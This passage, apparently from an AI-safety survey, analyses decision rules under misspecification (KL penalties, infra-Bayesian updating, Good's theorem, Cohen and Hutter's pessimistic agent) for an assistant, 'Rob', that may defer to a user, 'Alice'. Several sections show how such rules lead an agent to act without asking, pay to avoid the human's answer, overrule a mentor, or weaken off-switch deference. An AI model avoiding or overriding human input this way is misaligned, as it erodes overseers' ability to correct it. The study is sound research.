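With only the first model and λ = 20, the opponent chooses a distribution under which the hotel is worth 9.3 on average. This distribution's KL divergence from Rob's model is 0.65 nats, so the penalty is 20 × 0.65 = 13.0 and the total is 22.3.

The top row of the table contains the ordinary rules. If λ is infinite, every unstructured model carries an infinite penalty, which leaves maxmin over the structured models, or plain expected value if there is only one. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call an agent misspecification-neutral if it ranks two options as its structured models do whenever those models all give the same ranking. They prove that, within their framework, maxmin agents are the only such agents. Booking is the better option under both of Rob's structured models, with averages of 40 and 10, so a maxmin Rob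 books. If λ is below about 40, a misspecification-averse Rob turns down the hotel even though booking is better under both models.

In a 2021 version of the paper, Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that, with penalties of this type, the agent is still willing to bet on one event over another if every structured model makes the first at least as likely. It departs from a ranking that all its models share only for more complicated options, such as a hotel whose value could be anything in a range.

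The outer minimum over structured models follows from an assumption about caution. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues start with a ranking the agent could defend to anyone, in which one option beats another only if it does at least as well under every structured model, allowing for that model's errors. This leaves many pairs unranked. But the agent has to choose, so they assume that it takes a certain outcome over an uncertain one unless the defensible ranking favours the uncertain one. A designer who finds this too cautious can replace the minimum with an average, which a more general rule in the paper allows.

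### What the penalty covers and what it leaves out

This rule partly answers the complaint that designers can widen a prior only with possibilities they have thought of. Suppose that Rob's structured models all assume that Alice accepts 20% of the suggestions she dislikes, and that nobody has mentioned politeness. The rule still includes a distribution in which she accepts 70% of them, with a penalty of 0.58λ for each suggestion she dislikes, because the KL divergence between the two rates is 0.58 nats. It also includes, with a penalty, every other way in which her answers might fail to match what she wants.

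With a KL penalty, the opponent can't move any probability to an event that a structured model rules out, because the penalty would be infinite. If Rob has only the first hotel model, in which the value is never below −10, no λ will make him worry about a hotel worth −40. The bottom row of the table shows this limit. The rule also needs a list of possible states to spread probability over. Rob's list covers politeness because it includes the case in which Alice dislikes a suggestion and says yes. It wouldn't cover her dog if nothing on the list distinguished hotels that take dogs from hotels that don't.

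And somebody has to choose λ. Rob books at λ = 100 and refuses at λ = 20, and nothing in the theory favours one over the other. A designer faces the same problem when choosing the constant *a* in a coarsened posterior. (The table compares booking only with not booking. Asking Alice is a third option, and a cautious Rob would have to judge her answer by the same rule.)

### One model and the resemblance to risk aversion

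The column for a single structured model is older than the general theory. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced this case in 2001, drawing on control engineering, where designers want a controller to work even if their equations are slightly off. In their *multiplier* rule, the agent has a best guess *q*, doesn't fully trust it, and values each option at

$$V(f) = \min_p \left\{ E_p[u(f)] + \lambda D(p \,\|\, q) \right\} = -\lambda \log E_q\!\left[e^{-u(f)/\lambda}\right].$$

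The closed form on the right shows a weakness of the rule, which is that it ranks the options exactly as an agent would that fully trusted *q* and maximised the average of $-e^{-u/\lambda}$. The rankings match because taking a logarithm and multiplying by λ doesn't change the order of the options. Such an agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with a strong dislike of risk. Strzalecki (2011) proved a general version of this result in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, showing that multiplier preferences are exactly the ones that belong both to the broad family of penalty rules and to the family in which an agent has one probability distribution and transforms its utilities.

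So if Rob fears that his hotel model is wrong, with λ = 20, he makes the same bookings as he would if he were certain of the model but treated Alice as hating bad hotels more than she loves good ones. You can't tell from the bookings alone whether he doubts the model, which is awkward if the rule was meant to represent a doubt that ordinary Bayesian decision-making can't.

Strzalecki shows that a multiplier agent and a risk-averse agent can behave differently when some of the probabilities are objective. Suppose a bet pays 1 unit if a ball drawn from an urn is red. One urn has 50 red and 50 black balls, and another has 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A risk-averse agent who thinks red has a probability of one half in both urns values the two bets equally. A multiplier agent doubts only the probability for the unknown urn. At λ = 1, it values the bet on the known urn at 0.5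 and the bet on the unknown urn at 0.38. But all of Rob's probabilities about Alice come from his model of her, not from objective odds, so in his case the resemblance to risk aversion is nearly complete. Adding more structured models weakens the resemblance, because the minimum over them generally can't be rewritten as an average under one distribution.

### Concern that depends on how well the model fits

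The two attitudes also differ in how they should respond to evidence. A dislike of risk is a matter of taste that evidence gives no reason to change, but a fear that the model is wrong should fade if the model keeps predicting well and grow if it doesn't. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, builds this adjustment into the decision rule.

Lanzani's agent has a set of structured models and a prior over them, which it updates by Bayes' rule. To value an action, it applies the multiplier rule to each model separately and averages the results using its current beliefs. (It averages where Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues' main rule takes the worst case, so it fears misspecification but is neutral about ambiguity.) The new element is that λ changes with experience. In the notation used here, after *t* observations,

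$$\frac{1}{\lambda_t} = \frac{1}{c\,t} \log \frac{\text{probability of the data under the best unstructured model}}{\text{probability of the data under the best structured model}},$$

where *c* is a positive constant. The logarithm measures how much better the data could have been explained, and dividing by *t* gives the average shortfall per observation.

In a simple example, an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one loses 1, and staying out pays 0. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two possibilities, 90% and 40%. The 40% model is closer to the truth in KL divergence, so a Bayesian agent becomes certain of it and bets on tails for ever. It expects to win 0.2 per round but loses 0.2 on average, and it never learns that staying out would be better.

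Lanzani's agent also settles on 40%, but the gap between 40% and the true 60% is 0.081 nats per toss, so its concern $1/\lambda_t$ settles at 0.081/*c*. With these payoffs, the agent declines the bet on tails once its concern exceeds about 0.41, which happens for any *c* below 0.2. If the coin did land heads 40% of the time, the concern would shrink to zero and the agent would bet on tails and win on average.

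Lanzani proves that the rule works this way more generally. For each decision problem in a certain class, some value of *c* makes the agent both *safe* and *consistent*. A safe agent's average payoff ends up at least about as high as it could have guaranteed whatever happened. A consistent agent does about as well as possible if one of its models is nearly right. The main condition is that the same model fits best whichever action the agent takes. Rules under which concern always grows much faster or much slower than the average shortfall fail one of the two tests in some problem. An agent that is too lenient about bad fit acts like the Bayesian in the coin example, while one that is too demanding prepares for the worst outcome that its models don't strictly rule out.

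Some agents never settle on one policy. Lanzani describes a central bank whose simple models explain the effects of a conservative policy well, so its concern about misspecification fades and it tries a more aggressive policy. The models explain the effects of that policy badly, so the bank's concern returns and it goes back to the conservative policy.

Under Lanzani's rule, a bad fit changes Rob's decision directly, whereas a warning from a model check does not enter his own calculation. For polite Alice, the best of Rob's original hypotheses is "likes them, accepts 90%". Its fit falls short by 0.154 nats per suggestion, so his concern stays at 0.154/*c* however many answers he sees.

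But fit is measured only against what the agent observes. If Alice politely accepted 90% of the suggestions she dislikes, the false hypothesis would fit perfectly and Rob's concern would vanish. Lanzani's guarantees also assume that payoffs depend on the agent's action and the outcome it sees, as with the coin. Rob sees Alice's answer but never sees whether she enjoyed the dinner.

### Infra-Bayesianism

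In AI safety research, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning with sets of distributions, in 2020. They start from the premise that realizability can't hold for an agent in the real world. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that the physical world is computationally far more complex than the agent, so any family of hypotheses that included an exact description of it would be too large to use. The world also contains the agent itself and other agents that react to it.

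An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete, giving precise probabilities for some features of the world and only limits for others. In Appel and Kosoy's example of a household robot, fixed probabilities describe the movement of its arm and of the objects it handles fairly well. Describing the people around it requires a set of distributions, and their behaviour may depend on what the robot did earlier. The agent assumes the worst case for each incomplete part.

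This is close to maxmin over a credal set, but maxmin can lead to inconsistent choices when a player learns something new. In Ellsberg's urn, suppose a player must choose between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" after hearing that the ball isn't yellow. Before the draw, the maxmin player plans to choose "black or yellow", because its worst-case probability of winning is 2/3, compared with 1/3 for "red or yellow". After hearing the news, the player updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule. The probability of red is now at least 1/3, while the probability of black could be 0. The player therefore switches to "red or yellow", even though the original plan already took this news into account.

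Infra-Bayesianism prevents this reversal by keeping track of what would have happened otherwise. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the machinery. In place of a probability distribution μ, the basic object is a pair (*w*μ, *b*), where *w* is a weight and *b* is a fixed amount called an *offset*. It values a plan with return *g* at

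$$w\,E_\mu[g] + b,$$

and the agent uses the lowest such value over a whole set of pairs. When it observes an event *L*, each pair changes as follows:

$$(w\mu,\; b) \;\longrightarrow\; \left(w\mu \text{ restricted to } L,\;\; b + w\,E_\mu[g \text{ where } L \text{ fails}]\right).$$

The first part keeps the probabilities of what remains possible without yet scaling them up. The second part adds to the offset what the plan would have earned in the cases the observation ruled out. Finally, the agent rescales the whole set so that a return of 0 is still worth 0 and a return of 1 is still worth 1.

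In the urn, let *k* be the probability of black, anywhere from 0 to 2/3. After the player learns that the ball isn't yellow, red still has a weight of 1/3 and black a weight of *k*, with no rescaling needed. The offset is 2/3 − *k*, the probability of yellow times the 1 unit that both bets would have paid on it. "Black or yellow" is therefore worth *k* + (2/3 − *k*) = 2/3 whatever *k* is, while "red or yellow" is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − *k*), which is 1/3 at worst, so the player still chooses "black or yellow", as planned.

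If each hypothesis is a single precise distribution and the agent puts ordinary prior weights on the hypotheses, the update reduces to Bayes' rule. An agent can also combine the two kinds of uncertainty, using prior weights where it has grounds for them and assuming the worst case where it doesn't.

### Regret bounds when the model is incomplete

Much of the case for Bayesian learning rests on proofs that the learner eventually does well if its hypotheses include the truth. Appel and Kosoy prove similar results for incomplete hypotheses. In their setting, a hypothesis assigns to each action a convex set of distributions over what the agent will observe. The observation on each round can come from any distribution in the set, including one chosen adversarially in response to the agent's earlier actions.

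No agent can guarantee that it will do as well as the best action in hindsight against such an opponent, at least not in reasonable time. Appel and Kosoy therefore compare the agent with the maxmin value of a true model, which is the most that someone who knew the model could guarantee per round. *Regret* is the total shortfall from this value over *T* rounds. If several models are true of the world, an agent with low regret does about as well as the most favourable of them guarantees, so it also takes advantage of a world that isn't hostile.

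Their estimation method works like a betting market. Each model has a bettor who bets against the market's forecast whenever it falls outside what that model allows. An extra, pessimistic bettor profits when the forecast overestimates rewards. The method sets the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the forecast kept conflicting with a true model, that model's bettor would eventually own more than the total, which is impossible. The forecast therefore can't stay far from what a true model allows, or stay too optimistic, for long.

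For robots or programs that act in episodes of *H* steps, with *S* possible states and *A* actions, the regret over *T* episodes is at most about

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A\,T},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. When the number of episodes grows a hundredfold, this bound grows tenfold, whereas the best earlier bound for this setting grew about 22-fold. For a second class of problems, called robust linear bandits, they reduce the bound's dependence on the dimension of the model class from its square to the dimension itself.

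These guarantees show what can be learned in principle, but the algorithms aren't computationally efficient, and it is unknown whether an efficient one can match the episodic bound. With ten steps, ten states and five actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is no lower than the largest possible loss until about 500,000 episodes have passed.

Two assumptions matter more for preference learning. The first is that some model in the agent's class must still be true. This is much easier to satisfy than ordinary realizability, because a model can be as vague as "Alice accepts between 20% and 70% of the suggestions she dislikes". But a class whose models all stop at 30% would still exclude her. The second, which Lanzani's guarantees also require, is that the agent can calculate its reward from its actions and observations, which Rob can't do.

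### The trap-bandit test

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for small problems in which it repeatedly picks one of two arms, like slot machine levers.

In the first of their tests with uncertain rewards, the chance of a reward could change on every pull, between 0.3 and 0.7 for one arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average of 0.4 per pull. It would have kept doing so even if the first arm had kept giving higher rewards, because those rewards could have dropped once it switched. The Bayesian agents had priors concentrated on single extreme cases, and some of them chose worse. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have picked the second arm.

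The more informative test involves a trap. One arm pays 1 unit with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent must learn which is which. In a safe world, these are the only payoffs. In a risky world, each pull of the better-paying arm also has a small chance of causing a catastrophe that loses the agent 1,000 units. The Bayesian agent has a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has the same beliefs about the arms but no prior over safe and risky worlds, so it prepares for the worse of the two.

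| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always pick the arm that currently looks best. A version that explores more, by acting on hypotheses drawn at random from its posterior, did about as badly when its prior was wrong, with a catastrophe rate of 0.645.

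A cautious agent loses a lot of reward when the world is safe. The infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 equals the loss from pulling the worse arm 99 times, so the agent gave up nearly all the available gain to avoid a trap that was almost never present.

The test also provides less evidence about misspecification than the paper's framing suggests. The Bayesian's hypotheses include both the safe world and the risky one, so the true world is always among them. Its mistake is a prior of 1% where 99% was right, and with the right prior it matched the infra-Bayesian agent exactly. Even a moderately bad prior might have been enough to avoid the trapped arm. The reported regrets imply that pulling that arm loses about 9.6 units on average, while avoiding the better arm in a safe world loses 0.4. Once a Bayesian had learned which arm gave the higher reward, it would therefore avoid that arm if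 it gave the risky world a probability above about 4%.

A test of misspecification would need a danger that neither agent's hypotheses include. If the trap were on the lower-reward arm, the infra-Bayesian agent would keep pulling that arm until the first catastrophe, because it prepares for the worst case it knows of.

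## Whether a cautious agent asks the human or avoids the answer

The infra-Bayesian agent that Aryal and colleagues tested had nobody to ask about the trap, but Rob can ask Alice. Caution about the hotel gives him a reason to do so. If he is also cautious about her answer, however, the same rules can lead him to book without asking, or even to pay not to hear it.

### Doubt about her wants and doubt about her answers

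To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the hotel is worth 45 to Alice with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. These are the averages from the earlier version, so booking outright is still worth 40 and deferring to a reliable Alice is still worth 40.5. Let *h* be the probability that she doesn't want the hotel, and *e* the probability that her answer is misleading. Then

$$\text{booking} = 45(1-h) - 5h = 45 - 50h,$$

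$$\text{deferring} = 45(1-h)(1-e) - 5he.$$

A maxmin Rob looks only at each option's worst case. In the first case, he trusts her answers (*e* = 0) but doubts what she wants, so *h* could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.95. Booking and deferring are both worst at *h* = 0.95, where booking is worth 45 − 47.5 = −2.5 and deferring is worth 45 × 0.05 = 2.25. Doing nothing is worth 0, so he defers.

Now suppose he is sure that *h* is 0.1 but unsure how reliable she is, with *e* anywhere from 0 to 5%. Booking doesn't depend on her answer, so it is worth 40 under every model. Deferring is worth 40.5 − 41 × 0.05 = 38.45 at worst, so he books without asking.

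| What Rob doubts | Booking, at worst | Deferring, at worst | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her wants | −2.5 | 2.25 | Defers |
| Her answers | 40 | 38.45 | Books |
| Both | −2.5 | 1.9 | Defers |

In the second row, an ordinary Rob who thought every error rate from 0 to 5% equally likely would also book. But if the range were 0 to 2%, he would use the average of 1% and defer, since deferring would be worth 40.09 and booking 40. The maxmin Rob would still book without asking Alice purely because of his caution, since he considers only the 2% rate, at which deferring is worth 39.68.

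The last row is more encouraging. If *e* can be as high as 5%, Rob defers as long as his set includes a model in which the chance that Alice dislikes the hotel is above about 32%. So maxmin supports deference when some model makes acting look bad enough. But a wrong human model is an error about how Alice's answers relate to what she wants. A designer worried about that error would naturally widen the range for *e*, and if only that range is wide, Rob doesn't ask.

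### The error rate Rob tolerates under an entropy penalty

The rule with a KL penalty, also known as an entropy penalty, favours asking more often in this example. A lower λ means more fear that the model is wrong. At λ = 10, booking is worth

$$-10 \ln\!\left(0.9\,e^{-45/10} + 0.1\,e^{5/10}\right) = -10 \ln(0.1749) \approx 17.44.$$

The imagined opponent raises the probability that Alice dislikes the hotel from 10% to 94%. Booking then loses 2.14 units on average, but the penalty for moving so far from Rob's model adds back 19.58.

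If Rob defers, Alice gets 45 with probability 0.9(1 − *e*), −5 with probability 0.1*e*, and 0 otherwise. Putting these into the same formula gives

$$-10 \ln(0.1100 + 0.9549\,e).$$

With *e* = 0 this is 22.1, well above the value of booking. The two options are equal when 0.1100 + 0.9549*e* = 0.1749, or *e* ≈ 6.8%. An ordinary Rob stops deferring at 1.2%.

| λ | Booking | Deferring to a reliable Alice | Highest error rate at which Rob defers |
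|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| 20 | 30.0 | 32.7 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 17.4 | 22.1 | 6.8% |
| 5 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 16% |

This happens because, with a single model, the rule acts like risk aversion. The worst outcome Rob considers is a hotel that Alice hates. Her veto prevents that outcome, and a mistaken veto only leaves her with nothing.

Changing what a mistaken veto does can reverse the result. Suppose every other hotel is full. If Alice needs the room and Rob doesn't book it, she spends the night at the station, which is worth −45, while having the room is worth 0. If she doesn't need it, booking still leaves her 5 worse off. Each kind of mistake loses as much as before, so an ordinary Rob still stops deferring at an error rate *e* of 1.2%. At λ = 10, booking is now worth −10 ln(1.0649) and deferring is worth −10 ln(1 + 80.2*e*), so the cautious Rob stops at about 0.08%, because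 the worst outcome now comes from a mistaken veto rather than from booking. Designers who want caution to protect human control therefore need to be confident that inaction is safe, an assumption built into the off-switch game, where inaction has a value of zero.

The rule ignores any possibility that the model excludes. If Rob's model excludes misleading answers, he will therefore keep trusting every answer, however cautious he is about misspecification.

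### Good's theorem

An ordinary Rob might ignore Alice's answer, but he would never pay to avoid hearing it. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967. Suppose an agent can choose an action *a* now, or first learn which of several possible pieces of evidence *E* is true and then choose. Good's theorem is that

$$\sum_E P(E)\,\max_a E[u(a) \mid E] \;\ge\; \max_a E[u(a)].$$

The left side is the value of learning first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Learning first is strictly better if some possible evidence would change the choice.

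Bradley and Steele (2016) explain the proof in *Can free evidence be bad?* using a table with a row for each action and a column for each possible piece of evidence. An agent that chooses now has to take the same row in every column, while one that learns first can take the best entry in each column. The average of these best entries is never lower than the highest row average. In the hotel example with a reliable Alice, the best entry is 45 after a yes and 0 after a no, and their probability-weighted average is 40.5.

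The theorem has several premises:

- The agent has a single probability distribution and maximises expected utility.
- It is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the option that is best by its new beliefs.
- The evidence is free, meaning that learning it changes neither the available options nor how much any outcome is worth.

Even then, the guarantee is about averages. A particular answer can still be bad news, or mislead the agent into a worse choice.

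Neth doubts that real AI agents would satisfy the premises. Asking might not be free, since Rob's question could change what Alice wants. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a real agent could at best approximate it. A sensible agent would therefore give some probability to its own updating going wrong, and however small that probability is, such an agent does better in some situations by refusing free information. These problems apply to ordinary agents as well, whereas a maxmin Rob violates the first premise by design.

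### An answer that leaves Rob less sure

Take a different plan, which Alice likes with probability 1/2. It is worth 30 to her if she likes it and −10 if she doesn't, so carrying it out is worth 10 on average. Rob can ask her about it first. With probability *s* she answers sincerely, and otherwise she says the opposite of what she thinks. Rob has no idea what *s* is, so his set of models includes every value from 0 to 1. (He does know that her sincerity has nothing to do with whether she likes the plan.)

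She says yes half the time whatever *s* is, because ½*s* + ½(1 − *s*) = ½. If she does say yes, then

$$P(\text{likes} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{\tfrac12 s}{\tfrac12} = s.$$

Before the question, the probability that she likes the plan is exactly one half in every model in Rob's set. After a yes, it ranges from 0 to 1 across the models. A no has the same effect, since P(likes | no) = 1 − *s*. This is *dilation*, in which a precise probability becomes a range whatever the answer is.

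After a yes, the plan is worth 30*s* − 10(1 − *s*) = 40*s* − 10, and after a no, it is worth 30 − 40*s*. Either value could be as low as −10. Doing nothing is worth 0, so a maxmin Rob drops the plan whichever answer he gets. If he foresees this, he values asking at 0 and going ahead without asking at 10. He therefore avoids the question, and would give up as much as 10 units of value to do so.

Rob takes the minimum again after either answer, so he uses two worst cases that cannot both be true of Alice. After a yes, the worst case is that she always says the opposite of what she thinks, and after a no, it is that she is always sincere.

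Rob can avoid the question even if he knows something about *s*. If he knew that Alice was sincere at least 60% of the time, he would follow her answer once he heard it, but asking would be worth only 20 × 0.6 − 5 = 7 in the worst case, less than the 10 he expects without asking. He asks only if he is sure that she is sincere more than 75% of the time. A Bayesian with a prior over *s* never avoids the question. If his average for *s* is 50%, her answer is worthless to him, but he loses nothing by hearing it. If it is 90%, asking is worth 13.

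Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld published a problem of this kind in 2008. In Bradley and Steele's version, ten black and ten white marbles are split between two urns, ten in each, but the mix of colors in each urn is unknown. A fair coin decides which urn a marble is drawn from. A maxmin player accepts a bet on black at good odds, but would refuse the same bet after learning which urn the coin chose, and so pays not to be told.

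### Committing to a plan beforehand

Rob could instead choose a complete plan before he asks and stick to it. He has four to choose from.

| Plan | Value if she is sincere with probability *s* | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead whatever she says | 10 | 10 |
| Go ahead only if she says yes | 20*s* − 5 | −5 |
| Go ahead only if she says no | 15 − 20*s* | −5 |
| Never go ahead | 0 | 0 |

The first plan has the best worst case, so Rob goes ahead whatever she says. He ranks the second plan, deferring, below doing nothing. He no longer has a reason to avoid the question, but he has no use for the answer. Infra-Bayesian updating has the same effect here, because it keeps the value of what would have happened if she had given the other answer.

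The hotel example is a milder case of this. The maxmin Rob in it is sure that *h* is 0.1 and thinks that up to 5% of Alice's answers are misleading. If she says no, the hotel is worth between −5 (if none of her answers are misleading) and 11.1 (if 5% are). The worst case is negative, so he obeys her. But because he foresees that he would obey, hearing her answer is worth only 38.45 to him at worst, compared with 40 for booking, and he would give up as much as 1.55 units to avoid hearing it.

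An ordinary Rob who put the error rate at 5% would listen to Alice say no and book anyway. The maxmin Rob avoids asking her because he would accept her answer. If someone else made sure he heard it, he would be more obedient than the ordinary Rob.

### Is it irrational to avoid information?

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) treat results like these as a reason to reject ambiguity aversion altogether. They accept a test of rationality from the theory's defenders, under which a choice is rational if the person who made it wouldn't regret it after someone explained what it involved. The choices Ellsberg described may pass this test in a single bet, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that the choices fail it once the chooser also has to learn and choose again, and that a statistician who preferred not to look at the data should feel embarrassed.

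They go through the ways an ambiguity-averse agent could deal with the conflict between its plan and its later choice, and find each one unacceptable. In Rob's case the options look like this:

- A *naive* Rob doesn't foresee the conflict. He asks, intending to go ahead whatever Alice says, and then drops the plan. If asking had a small cost, he would end up worse off than if he had done nothing from the start.
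- A *sophisticated* Rob foresees the conflict and doesn't ask.
- A Rob who adjusts his beliefs to fit the plan could discard whichever models would make him abandon it. After a yes, he would decide that Alice is sincere at least 25% of the time. After a no, he would decide that she is sincere at most 75% of the time.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs like the last Rob's no longer respond only to facts. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead allow only sets of models for which what the agent plans to do matches what it later chooses. Rob would then have to let the probability that Alice likes the plan range from 0 to 1 before he asks, as well as after. He would have no reason to avoid the question, but only because he would no longer go ahead without an answer, and would not go ahead with one either.

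Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people make Ellsberg's choices because they take a rule of thumb that works when an opponent can manipulate the odds and misapply it to an urn that nobody can tamper with. That explanation fits the dilating Rob quite well, because he guards against Alice as if she could choose how sincere to be after seeing what would hurt most.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, argues that avoiding information need not count against a theory of choice under ambiguity. By his account, such a theory can have any two of three attractive features, but not all three: unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, later choices that depend only on what is still possible, and later choices that always match the original plan. An agent that gives up the third has to trade off information against commitment. When it declines to learn something, it is protecting its plan from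 its own later preferences, as a smoker does by flushing away cigarettes. If it could commit itself, information would never have negative value, because it could plan to ignore what it learned.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated the comparison with smoking. They argue that a person can drop a decision rule they have adopted, unlike a craving, which is a fact about the body. Siniscalchi answers that if someone still has these preferences after thinking them over, then those are their preferences, and that the embarrassment reflects the critics' own taste.

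Siniscalchi's defence works for a person choosing for herself, since she may have any coherent attitude to her own uncertainty. It is much less reassuring for Alice, who has to live with Rob's choices. Without commitment he doesn't ask her, and with commitment he asks but ignores her answer. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's point that one can drop such a decision rule is also stronger for a machine than for a person, because a designer chose Rob's rule.

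Neth uses the same results against the claim that uncertain machines will always defer. He adds that even agents with precise probabilities will avoid evidence that might mislead them if they follow certain rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes. He finds it reasonable to reply that designers should not build such agents, but he sees a drawback, because many people are themselves sensitive to risk and ambiguity and might want an assistant that shares their attitude.

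Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, gives another defense of sets of probabilities. It responds to critics who cite a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White, which has the same structure as the question to Alice. A friend paints over a fair coin and writes a claim on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. If you know nothing about the claim, seeing the coin land makes your probability of heads spread from one half to the whole range from 0 to 1. The critics argue that since you knew this would happen, you should either have had the wide range all along or not trust your later self. Molinari rejects the principle behind this argument and proposes two weaker ones, under which agents with sets of probabilities always treat their better-informed selves as experts. These agents value evidence in that sense, but Molinari acknowledges that they may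 still be allowed to pay to avoid it. The principles also concern whether Rob treats himself as an expert after hearing Alice, not whether he treats Alice as one.

### A rule that permits asking

Bradley and Steele think that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational but having imprecise beliefs is not. To keep both views, they settle on a permissive decision rule, which rules out an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every probability distribution in the set that represents the agent's beliefs.

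Bradley and Steele explain the problem with maxmin by imagining the set of distributions as a committee. Good's theorem applies to each member separately, so every member would like to hear the evidence if that member alone could decide what to do next. But the committee decides together, and members who expect it to choose badly may prefer that it learn nothing. Under maxmin, members know the committee will choose whatever its most pessimistic member thinks least dangerous, whereas under the permissive rule they don't know which of the allowed options it will choose. Bradley and Steele prove that the permissive rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, though it sometimes permits this. They note that earlier results rule out doing any better.

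Rob may therefore ask about the plan or go ahead without asking, and after a no he may drop the plan or carry it out. A designer could add an instruction to do what Alice would want whenever the rule doesn't settle the choice, which means asking if asking is allowed and obeying if obeying is allowed. The Rob who thinks that 0 to 5% of Alice's answers are misleading would then defer about the hotel. Deferring is worth between 38.45 and 40.5 and booking is worth 40, so neither is better under every model.

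The instruction has no effect once every model agrees. If Rob's range were 2% to 5%, booking would be better at every value in it, and the rule would forbid deferring. His indecision protects Alice only as long as she is reliable enough in at least one of his models.

### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is cautious about its plans and can hand control to a *mentor*, which may be a person or a policy the designers already trust. The agent is a mathematical idealisation, and the general version would be too slow to run.

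The agent starts with a prior over a list of models of the world and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then finds the policy with the best worst-case reward over those models, with later rewards discounted. This is maxmin over a set of models that shrinks and shifts as the agent learns.

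To decide whether to hand control to the mentor, the agent keeps a second posterior, over models of how the mentor behaves. It draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and calculates how well things would go in that world if that mentor took charge. The mentor chooses the next action if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

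In this comparison, the agent judges its own plan by the worst case and the mentor by a random draw. In the dilation example, Rob judged Alice's advice by its worst case too, which is why he avoided it. Suppose he had instead judged it by a random draw of *s*, with every value equally likely. Deferring is worth 20*s* − 5, which exceeds the 10 he expects from going ahead when *s* is above 75%. Without the random margin, he would therefore defer a quarter of the time.

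Cohen and Hutter prove three main results. In the long run, the agent's own policy earns at least as much reward as the mentor's. The probability that the agent calls on the mentor falls towards zero. With a high enough β, the agent probably never takes an action that causes an event that has never happened before, though the mentor might.

The last result holds even if nobody has thought of the event or could recognise it straight away. For any such event, we can construct a pessimistic model that agrees with the true one until the event happens, then gives zero reward for ever. The two models predict the same observations until then, so the pessimistic model's probability stays a fixed fraction of the true model's. If β is high enough, the agent always includes the pessimistic model in its worst case, and so assigns zero value to any plan that would cause the event straight away. The agent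 stays careful because of a doubt that the data can never settle, a kind of doubt that was useless to the Rob who averaged over it.

The chance that the agent causes the event is at most (1 − β) divided by the prior probability of that pessimistic model. If the prior is one in a million, keeping this bound below 1% requires a β above 0.99999999. More obscure events have lower priors and need an even higher β, so no single setting gives the same protection against all of them. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which would raise the agent's confidence in the true model before the agent takes over.

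If nobody had disabled an off switch before, doing so would count as an unprecedented event, so the agent would probably leave the switch alone. This protects the means of correction more strongly than any of the cautious Robs does. But the theorem also covers welcome novelties, so the mentor has to be the first to try them.

The agent does less well on asking, because the mentor acts only when the agent calls, and the agent calls less and less often. It also doesn't end up as a copy of the mentor, however high β is. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to pick heads or tails, although heads always gives a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. The agent comes to pick heads more than half the time, which earns it more reward. Overruling the mentor is harmless there because the agent sees its reward after every action, but Rob doesn't see his. If his designers used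 her acceptances as the reward, the first theorem would guarantee only that he eventually collects at least as many of them as the mentor would.

All three results also assume realizability, which means that the true world must be on the agent's list of models and the mentor's true policy must be on its list of mentor policies. Cohen and Hutter call the first assumption innocuous if the list includes every computable model, but no real computer could run an agent with that list. A version that could run would need shorter lists. If the mentor's true policy were missing, the agent could settle on a model in which the mentor performs worse than she really does, and stop deferring to her too soon.

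## Deference that does not depend on the learned model

Most of the agents discussed so far defer only when their own calculations favour it, so an error in the calculation can end the deference. Designers could instead build the agent to stop when told to, whatever it has inferred about the person giving the instruction. Carey argues for this with small games, which also show how easily it can fail.

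### A sign error and a shutdown button

In each game, a robot chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to the human, and a risky one, worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only the human knows which is correct. She tells the robot which action to take. The robot treats her order as evidence about θ and then takes the action it calculates is best for her.

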